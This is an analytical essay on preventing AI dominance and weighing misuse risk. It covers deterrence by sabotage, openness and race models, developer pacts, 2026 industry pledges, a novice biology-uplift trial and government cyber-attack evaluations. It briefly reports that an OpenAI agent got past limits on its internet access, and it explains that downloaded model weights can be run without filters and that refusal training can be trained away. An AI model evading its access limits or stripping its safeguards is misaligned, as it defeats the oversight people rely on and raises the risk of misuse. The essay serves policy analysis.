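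In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also want to prevent one project from dominating the world, but they would do it with threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence is in danger whether or not the rival can control the system, so it has good reason to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. If every major power knows this, none will dare make an open bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

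A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly degrade the training of new models, openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and, if those steps failed, bomb the site. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat already exists, because attacking a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. Burying the data centre could triple to quintuple construction time, and hackers or disloyal staff could still reach it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states declare in advance how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary services. AI systems might one day carry out those inspections and report only whether a site had broken the rules.

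This approach requires less of those who have to resist. They don't need AI as good as the leader's, because they act before the leader has a decisive advantage. They also need fewer defences against superintelligence if nobody builds one. A state's intelligence service is also better equipped than most recipients of a shared model to notice a secret project.

Rivals would find it hard to know when to act. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not better algorithms running in an old one, and METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance rather than new hardware. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that espionage is easy, because one unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone is enough to spy on most companies. That may be true of today's companies, but a leader that expected sabotage would have good reason to improve its security and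 keep copies of its weights elsewhere, so an attack might only delay the project. A rival could also mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

Deterrence also protects states better than it protects the people in them. A president who used AI to take over their own country would threaten its citizens first, and foreign governments might see no reason to intervene. A small country that couldn't sabotage a superpower's data centres would have to rely on another superpower to decide when to do it. Wide distribution is at least meant to give citizens and small countries some power of their own.

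Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not deter. They would track advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium, and they want an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. They are much less worried about theft by a rival superpower. They say that keeping such a rival out completely is implausible and that trying would drive away many foreign researchers, whereas public release would put the weights permanently within terrorists' reach. They can therefore accept a small gap between the great powers, but not open publication as the way to produce it.

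Sharing and deterrence also obstruct each other. States have to watch every additional organisation capable of a dangerous project, and deterrence works only on organisations that respond rationally to threats. The two approaches are compatible for models below the danger threshold, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say that technology which mainly helps defenders should spread widely. But they think AI often helps attackers more, especially in biology and against power grids and water systems, whose operators can take years to install security updates. Buterin expects defenders with good AI to overcome much of that disadvantage.

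## Setting terms between developers who agree to share

Developers who want to prevent a monopoly on advanced AI without threatening to sabotage one another could agree to share. Bostrom (2016) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing makes a monopoly less likely, but that its main drawback is bringing competitors closer together, which leaves the leader little time to spare for safety.

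Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and ideas as soon as possible. Once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them end up near the front. Suppose the leader then needs six months to design, install and test a way of controlling its system, and can't begin until the rest of the system works. If its nearest rival is less than six months behind, the leader may lose first place by doing this work. Or suppose safe AI runs a hundred times slower than unsafe AI. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower system for a while, and perhaps use the time to negotiate worldwide restrictions. In a close race, a rival with a faster, less safe system would overtake any developer that did this.

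Bostrom gives six months only as an example, but with today's lags between developers, a pause that long would use up most or all of a leader's advantage.

A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each rival independently had a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of going ahead without safeguards, the chance of at least one doing so would be 19 per cent with two rivals and 65 per cent with ten.

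Bostrom accepts that openness makes it harder for a small group to take everything, but he suspects that its political effects are bad overall for anyone trying to avoid extinction or an equally permanent disaster. This is because openness makes a "singleton" less likely, meaning a world with a single highest authority that can settle global disputes. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also carry out the wishes of a great many people. Without one, there may be nobody to stop the misuse of a weapon that is cheap to make and nearly impossible to defend against. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today may prefer openness, because it could bring the benefits of AI sooner and spread them more widely. Most people would be better off with a guaranteed small share of an enormously rich future than with a gamble on a large share.

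Openness may even help a small group to win. In a model that Bostrom calls too simple to be realistic, building AI takes several key ideas, and every researcher has the same chance of finding each one. In an illustration with made-up numbers, a lone researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any given idea in time, and a group of ten has about a 63 per cent chance. If three ideas are missing and everyone works in secret, the group is almost 300 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If other people have published two of the three, the group is less than 7 times as likely to find the last one. This smaller gap matters if the last step is an insight that people can use on hardware many already own, but much less if that step takes a data centre, as now seems more likely.

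### Which kinds of openness help

The argument so far applies to science and source code. Bostrom comes to different conclusions about other things a developer could disclose.

| What the developer discloses | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | A monopoly is less likely | Less time for safety |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Others can use and improve them | Some methods may also make AI more capable |
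| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have less reason to fear the developer's success | Little, if technical details stay private |

In a 2017 paper in *Global Policy*, Bostrom recommended partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He thinks openness about safety methods and goals is probably good whether one cares mainly about the present generation or about all future ones. Outsiders are especially useful for safety work because a team can fool itself about safety more easily than about capability, which it can test directly.

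A developer could also publish its science early on, when it gives up little by doing so, and stop as the dangerous stage approaches. Sutskever had proposed this to his colleagues at OpenAI a few months before. Bostrom points out that openness a developer can reverse doesn't commit it to sharing the results. To reassure rivals that they won't lose everything, developers need something harder to undo. He suggests that they hold shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a trusted third party to monitor progress and settle disputes.

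### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the tradeoff between speed and safety mathematically. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

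In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model then gives the level of safety at which no team could do better by changing its own level.

The table below applies the formulas to illustrative cases with μ = 2, meaning that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

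| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If neither of the two hostile teams in the first row knows how capable either team is, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The added risk cancels the gain, so both teams take full precautions.

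A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. It can win only if its rival is weaker still, so it has little to lose. With a capability of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of only 0.25.

When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from a close race. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. That gives it almost a 10 per cent chance of success, which a fully hostile rival prefers to letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4 and accept a 60 per cent chance of disaster. In general, if Δ is the gap between the top two teams, the leader's safety level is

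*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1.

Under this formula, sharing makes such a race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Sharing capability reduces the lead, Δ, which is bad for safety, but it may also reduce the enmity, *e*, if the rival owns part of the leader or trusts it to share the benefits. In the example above, halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, but if the same deal also halved the lead, safety would stay at 0.4. Giving rivals a stake in the leader's success might meet this condition, but publishing everything to strangers probably would not.

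The paper's warning about information has exceptions. If capability matters little and the teams are not very hostile, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. For example, with two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if both capabilities are known to both teams, 78 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 50 per cent if neither team knows either.

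Teams in the model also choose their safety levels only once, so they can't make a promise, check whether the others are keeping it and punish those who aren't. Any real pact would rely on all three.

### A pact that fails if the lead is too large or too small

In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a race with many rounds. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

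In their model, one state is ahead of another in AI. Each state decides in each period whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. Ordinary discoveries are useful at once. Any discovery at the frontier may also be "transformative AI", which ends the race and leaves the winner permanently better off and the loser permanently worse off.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing. The laggard gets technology without paying for it, and the leader gets rid of its competitor. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying anything new.

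One of the draft's numerical examples shows how the size of the gap matters. A state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each frontier discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one. The leader should therefore need about ten discoveries, which would take 25 periods. Winning adds 1 to a state's payoff in every later period, and losing subtracts 4.

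| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would rather race | Accepts the pact | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Pact |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Would rather race | Race |

A developer one discovery behind the leader has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, the leader is so likely to win without the pact that the leader has no reason to share. The pact holds only when the gap is two discoveries, or about five periods of research. A period has no fixed length, so the gap can't be converted into months.

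The range of suitable gaps depends on the stakes. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader won't share at any gap, because it has too little to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up even without a pact. If they are worth too much, no gap is suitable. This last case is worrying for today's developers, because ordinary progress in AI already earns them tens of billions of dollars a year.

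The draft also explains why the leader can't always pay the laggard to stop. The laggard would do no research while it took the money, so the gap would grow until the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or break it early. Sharing technology keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

However, the pact avoids a race by letting the leader reach transformative AI first, and after that the laggard's threat to resume racing is worthless. Anyone who mainly fears a decisive advantage would also want a promise about how the leader will use the technology, and a way to enforce it. Stafford and Trager treat limits on the winner's use of its technology as outside the scope of their model.

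### The nuclear precedent

Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only stopped the weapons from spreading. Other countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and several of the objectors could have built one within about a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and the final text obliged all parties to share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

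Nobody knows how much of this restraint came from the exchange. American guarantees of protection also mattered, and a historian whom Stafford and Trager cite as disagreeing with them denies that the treaty was a trade. He notes that the United States hadn't committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Civilian nuclear help may also have backfired, since some studies find that states receiving it were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most of the main suppliers began to help only countries that had signed non-proliferation agreements.

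AI developers would have a harder time with such an exchange because it requires people to be able to tell the safe technology from the dangerous one. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons use much of the same knowledge, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. A model that is good at ordinary programming may need little more to become good at AI research or hacking, so sharing it for programming could give the recipient most of what those dangerous uses require.

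### Karnofsky's cautious developer

Karnofsky's 2022 scenario includes more of the practical details that these models leave out. A company called Magma believes it could build transformative AI within a year, and expects to have six months to two years before anyone else could deploy something similar. Its own system might escape control if it goes ahead, but a less careful company might build one if it holds back. Karnofsky also imagines an agency, which could be anything from a private charity to a treaty organisation, that monitors AI projects and puts pressure on dangerous ones. He assumes that Magma and the agency are both trying to do the right thing and trust each other.

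At first, Magma works on making its system safe and protecting it from theft. It gives everyone evidence about the dangers and methods for reducing them, but shares anything that would speed up AI development only with developers it considers cautious. It might also sell shares to competitors, or make agreements or merge with them, so that they have less reason to race. In 2022, companies disagreed widely about which of them would matter, so Karnofsky expected such deals to become easier once it was clear who was likely to lead. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing who is ahead can make the race more dangerous, which is a reason not to wait for that clarity.

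Once Magma has a powerful, safe AI system, it deploys it widely before anyone can deploy a dangerous one. Its products find and repair weaknesses in software and monitor for signs that AI systems are out of control. They also compete for customers, which leaves less money for the makers of dangerous systems. The agency might let countries buy these products only if they accept inspections. Meanwhile, Magma uses its AI to build better AI, so that cautious developers together stay ahead of reckless ones.

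This is a form of wide distribution, but it depends on the cautious group keeping its lead. Karnofsky wants safe systems to be widely used, but only a few developers to be able to build the next ones. He thinks success would be much harder to imagine if incautious developers proliferated.

He gives several reasons why the plan could fail. Safety methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on more advanced ones. Attackers may have such an advantage that a few dangerous systems cause a catastrophe even if safe ones have several times their resources. Reckless developers may also spend more and pull ahead. In any of these cases, he thinks the agency might have to ask governments to suppress dangerous projects, if necessary by cyberattack or a threat of military force.

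Even after the danger from uncontrolled AI had passed, several groups might still be trying to dominate the world. Karnofsky suggests that a company like Magma might then help a beneficial coalition gain or strengthen its dominance. He also considers a negotiated settlement in which different powers govern different parts of the world. Anyone who objects to a decisive advantage in principle will find it hard to accept helping a coalition dominate, because this relies on the winners being good and staying good.

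### What a pact would have to settle

The best argument for a pact is that it can give developers time they would not have in a close race. In a hypothetical example, three developers are a month apart and the nearest outsider is nine months behind the last of them. None of them can stop alone for six months without losing ground to the other two, but if all three stop together, they still finish ahead of the outsider. The lead that matters is then the group's lead over everyone else. A pact that covered only American companies would have a much smaller margin than in this example, since researchers estimate that Chinese models are about three to eight months behind.

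Developers making a pact must first decide who may join. Karnofsky leaves open how to decide who is cautious enough, and Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and concerned with safety, whether or not they are. Membership should therefore depend on conduct that outsiders can observe, such as whether a developer lets inspectors examine unreleased models and has delayed a product when the inspectors found a problem.

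A careful developer may also be unlucky and build an unsafe system. Two readers of Karnofsky's scenario imagined one company with a 10 per cent chance of producing an AI that reliably shares human values and another with a 4 per cent chance. After testing its system, the first company will usually find that its prospects are worse than it had hoped, and perhaps worse than the second company's. The readers proposed that developers agree in advance to deploy whichever system proves safest, whoever built it. Such an agreement would be valuable, but it could require a company to give up the largest prize in its industry because of a test result.

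The members have to decide what to exchange. Everyone, including outsiders, should get safety methods that don't also make AI much more capable. Members might also get older research. Stafford and Trager suggest either sharing everything up to a certain date or disclosing particular milestones on a schedule. A fixed six-month delay would give the leader a growing advantage as progress sped up, so the members would have to shorten it. Owning shares in one another's companies would reduce enmity without revealing technical secrets. It would also give a losing developer some of the profit, but no say in how the winner uses its power.

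A sharing deal can work without perfect checks on compliance. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do research in secret but may choose not to if the transformative discovery is probably far off or if accidents are likely and damaging. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but the deal may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share. The draft also argues that large-scale cheating would show up in hiring and purchases. That is less reassuring now that AI does a growing share of the research, because a company can speed up without hiring, although it would still need compute.

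Armstrong and colleagues found that developers' knowledge of each other's progress can add to the danger. An outside monitor could reduce this problem by telling members whether everyone is keeping the agreement, without revealing who is ahead or by how much. Members would still learn something about the leader from each discovery they receive.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a pact between states mainly needs a way to check compliance. They describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that nobody races and will race only if it expects the other to. In an invented example, a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6, racing against the other at 3 and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 43 per cent likely to do the same, and inspections can provide that confidence.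 If it valued racing alone at 12, it would race whatever the other did, and inspections alone wouldn't help.

Katzke and Futerman think a country would gain little by racing alone, because doing so could provoke a war, produce an AI that nobody controls or destroy democracy in the country that wins. A government that believed it could avoid all three would see more to gain. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, two conditions that have helped arms inspectors in the past. But so far, the most advanced models have come from companies that sell access to them and use the same kinds of data centres for research and for customers, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are being used for, which is harder than finding them.

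Outsiders need a reason not to undermine the pact. Members could offer them safety methods and hosted access in return for inspections, and let them join if they meet the test. Otherwise, outsiders may see the pact as a cartel presented as a safety measure, much as many countries saw the first draft of the nuclear treaty. Members also have to keep their pooled work from leaking.

Competition law limits what developers can agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrict output by agreement, and a joint promise to delay new models could be seen as doing that. A good motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Joint research is easier to justify because a 1984 law requires courts to weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. European law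 allows some agreements that restrict competition if consumers get a fair share of the benefits. A merger between leading developers would need approval from the competition authorities and would concentrate power even if approved. Developers would run less legal risk if a government required the same delay of all of them. Some people have also proposed an antitrust exemption for developers who also commit to open releases.

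### OpenAI's promise and the pledges of 2026

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

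In the terms of the 2013 model, OpenAI was promising to act as if it had zero enmity towards a careful rival. If rivals believed the promise, they could take more care. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and no outside body can overrule it. The clause would also do nothing to prevent a decisive advantage, because it would remove one of the leader's main competitors and add that competitor's staff, and perhaps its compute, to the leading project. It makes sense only for someone who worries more about developers racing carelessly than about how powerful the winner becomes.

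OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It still competes with Anthropic, which employs many former OpenAI staff, and each can argue that the other doesn't meet the conditions. The wording makes this easy because a company in a close race can always claim to be the project most likely to succeed.

The pledges of September 2026 require less and are easier to check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, while Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Separate commitments by each company also avoid some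 of the legal risk of an agreement between competitors.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example of such access, though METR began it in August, before the pledge. If other developers also open their internal data to evaluators and redact the published results, the evaluators will know much more than the public about who is ahead. A pact's monitor would need roughly that knowledge, based on comparable evidence about every member.

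Developers have made less progress on pacing. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures may make each company more careful, but they don't limit how fast it trains its next model, and the accord is voluntary.

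Developers have slowed down on their own, however. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped most work with its most capable models after one of its agents got past limits on its internet access. So even a company in a close race will sometimes give up time for safety, at least after an incident it can't ignore. OpenAI's rivals had not promised to wait, and it could resume whenever it judged its own safeguards good enough.

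## Weighing the misuse that wider access allows

OpenAI's founders expected the many decent people who had AI to restrain the few who would misuse it. That won't work if one person can cause a catastrophe before others notice. The risk of such a catastrophe depends on how many people have the system and how likely each of them is to use it to cause one.

Suppose each of *N* recipients has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

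1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in ten million, a figure invented for illustration, the chance grows as follows.

| Recipients | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 63% |

Even if each of a developer's ten million customers is almost certainly harmless, the developer could still expect one of them to cause a catastrophe within a year or two.

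*p* should include only the danger that the shared system adds, since some people could do great harm without it. It is the share of recipients who would attempt a catastrophe, multiplied by how much the system raises their yearly chance of success. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million. If the share is one in a million, a *p* of one in ten million means that the system raises each such person's yearly chance of success by 10 percentage points. If that seems too high, a smaller *p* would be appropriate.

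### Comparing the risk with the benefit

Suppose that sharing cuts the yearly chance of a harmful decisive advantage from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, and that a misuse catastrophe would be equally bad. These figures are invented too. Sharing is then worthwhile if it adds less than three percentage points of misuse risk, and it breaks even at

*N* = ln(1 − 0.03) / ln(1 − *p*),

which is about 305,000 recipients. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

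| Assumption | Break-even number of recipients |
|---|---|
| As above | 305,000 |
| *p* is one in a million | 30,500 |
| *p* is one in 100 million | 3 million |
| Sharing cuts the chance of a decisive advantage only to 9% | 100,000 |
| Sharing cuts it to 5% | 513,000 |
| A misuse catastrophe is ten times as bad as a decisive advantage | 30,000 |
| A misuse catastrophe is a tenth as bad | 3.6 million |
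| Defences stop nine in ten attacks that would have succeeded | 3 million |
| Sharing lowers the other danger for three years, but misuse stays possible for ten | 78,000 |

If sharing doesn't make a decisive advantage less likely, no number of recipients is worth the risk.

The calculation also treats the benefit as fixed, but the benefit too depends on who the recipients are. Rival developers and governments are best able to notice and resist a bid for dominance, and there are at most a few hundred of them. On the original assumptions, a thousand recipients would add only 0.01 percentage points of misuse risk. The next ten million would add most of the risk while doing much less to restrain the leader. However, a government or large company counts as more than one recipient, because thousands of its staff may be able to use the system and one of them could steal it.

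Nobody knows *p*, and that uncertainty changes the break-even number. Suppose someone thinks *p* is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in a million, one in ten million, one in 100 million or one in a billion. The middle value is still one in ten million, but the break-even number falls from 305,000 to about 14,000, because when there are few recipients, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that *p* is one in 100,000.

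On this view, the chance of a catastrophe is about 55 per cent with ten million recipients. Halving their number lowers it only to 49 per cent, while cutting it to a thousand lowers the chance to 0.2 per cent. Bostrom makes a similar point about motives, estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows within several powers of ten how destructive a new technology would be.

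Recipients differ, but if the developer can't tell them apart, the average *p* still gives the right answer for a random group. The break-even number rises about tenfold if the developer can recognise and refuse nine in ten of the dangerous recipients.

Defences are harder to include because the recipients may supply some of them, and the formula has no term for this. If recipients use the system to protect themselves and others, *p* falls as *N* rises, which is what OpenAI's founders hoped for.

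Recipients' chances of success also depend on shared factors. Once one person publishes a way round a model's safeguards, everyone's chance goes up at once. On the other hand, it may be impossible to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction even with a given model's help. If the chance that it is possible is only 2 per cent, the risk can't exceed 2 per cent however many people have the model, and the three-point benefit in the example would outweigh it.

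### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Biology is the field where people most fear that a few individuals could kill millions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with the practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody gave the participants a procedure or told them which materials to use.

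The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
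| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. The gap in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance, although the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

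The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The upper limit of 2.62 is more informative, though it comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

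The participants' experience partly explains why models that do well in biology exams helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps.

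A ratio like this can be used in the misuse calculation if the risk without AI is known. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that each recipient had a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe without AI. Multiplying this by 1.42 adds 0.42 in ten million, which makes the break-even number about 725,000 recipients. That number falls to 188,000 at the trial's upper limit, and it would be 34,000 if AI raised the chance of success tenfold.

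The trial can't supply the rest of *p*. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials. They also did the tasks separately rather than as one complete project. This suggests that a real attack would be harder. But the trial covered only novices, and a trained biologist could catch a model's mistakes and might gain more from using it.

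The models in the study are also old. Participants started with models that included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers have released several generations since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models.

### Tests on simulated computer networks

The evidence on hacking is more recent and more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the 32-step network attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts in July 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

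A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models far exceeded that trend. So by the end of July, anyone who could download and run K3 had access to a much less reliable form of an ability that no model had demonstrated before April.

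These simulations are easier than real attacks. The model starts with access to an undefended network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks it already has access to, but AISI can't say whether it would succeed against good defences. Breaking into a small company is not the kind of catastrophe in the formula. The tests show that frequent, moderate harm is becoming easier, but they provide little evidence about the chance that one person will bring down a country's power supply.

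They also affect how a developer should judge a model before release. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attacker who spends more on running the same weights can therefore get more out of them. Running them also gets cheaper every year, so a model that passes a safety test at release may fail a better-funded test two years later.

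### Why safeguards on open weights don't bind

Filters and account monitoring run on the host's computers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but the recipient can train it away, as Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten. This takes far less compute than training the model did, because the recipient is only changing how the model responds, not teaching it a new field.

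Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives more lasting protection, because recipients then have to supply that material themselves. But much of what helps an attacker is also ordinary biology or programming, so a developer can't remove all of it without making the model less useful. For open weights, the cautious assumption is that *p* describes the model with its safeguards removed. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models without filters, so the trial is closer to open weights than to a normal hosted service.

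A developer that releases a model's weights also can't take them back, whereas Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5. The developer can delete its own copy or issue a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it and can pass it on. Licences and laws deter only people who are afraid to break them. The developer doesn't know how many copies exist, so it has no reliable value for *N*.

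The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it is misguided to treat open models as inherently more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones, and that restrictions on open models would do more harm to innovation and liberty. Restrictions would harm both. But Cato does little to answer the objection that a developer can correct a mistake after releasing a closed model but not after publishing an open one.

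Supporters of open weights also argue that people who would misuse such models will get them anyway. If another developer would publish an equally good model four months later, a release now adds only four months of misuse, but rivals also benefit only four months sooner. The argument is therefore a reason to discount both the risk and the benefit.

Access will widen anyway as training gets cheaper, so withholding a model only delays this. The value of the delay depends on whether people can use the time to build defences that work.

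### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence–defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders when both have it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument that some technologies could give attackers a disastrous advantage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

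His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, a world of billions would have hundreds of them. In another example, five moderately skilled people work for a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions, so one such group would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

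Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He describes the present world as one in which states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no global authority can solve the most serious common problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

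If he is right, a single cheap and catastrophic technology could defeat any decentralised defence. For example, if there are twenty ways to kill millions of people and defenders with excellent AI can stop nineteen of them, a well-informed attacker will use the twentieth. Giving everyone more AI doesn't help if a defence is physically impossible, or if it takes years to build and the weapon takes weeks.

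This argument is hard to answer if such a technology exists and AI would put it within reach of ordinary people, but nobody has shown either. Since cheap training will eventually spread the capability even without sharing, preventing misuse would require somebody to control advanced AI permanently and be strong enough to stop everyone else from building it. Many supporters of sharing would find that as frightening as the misuse. Bostrom's general solution has a similar drawback. He describes a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack, at a cost of perhaps less than 1 per cent of world output. An authority that could run this system would have something close to a decisive advantage. If wide sharing caused a few disasters, the public might demand such an authority.

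Bostrom also suggests narrower measures against particular dangers. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. This is the biological counterpart of hosted access, and it would make an attack harder whatever model the attacker had.

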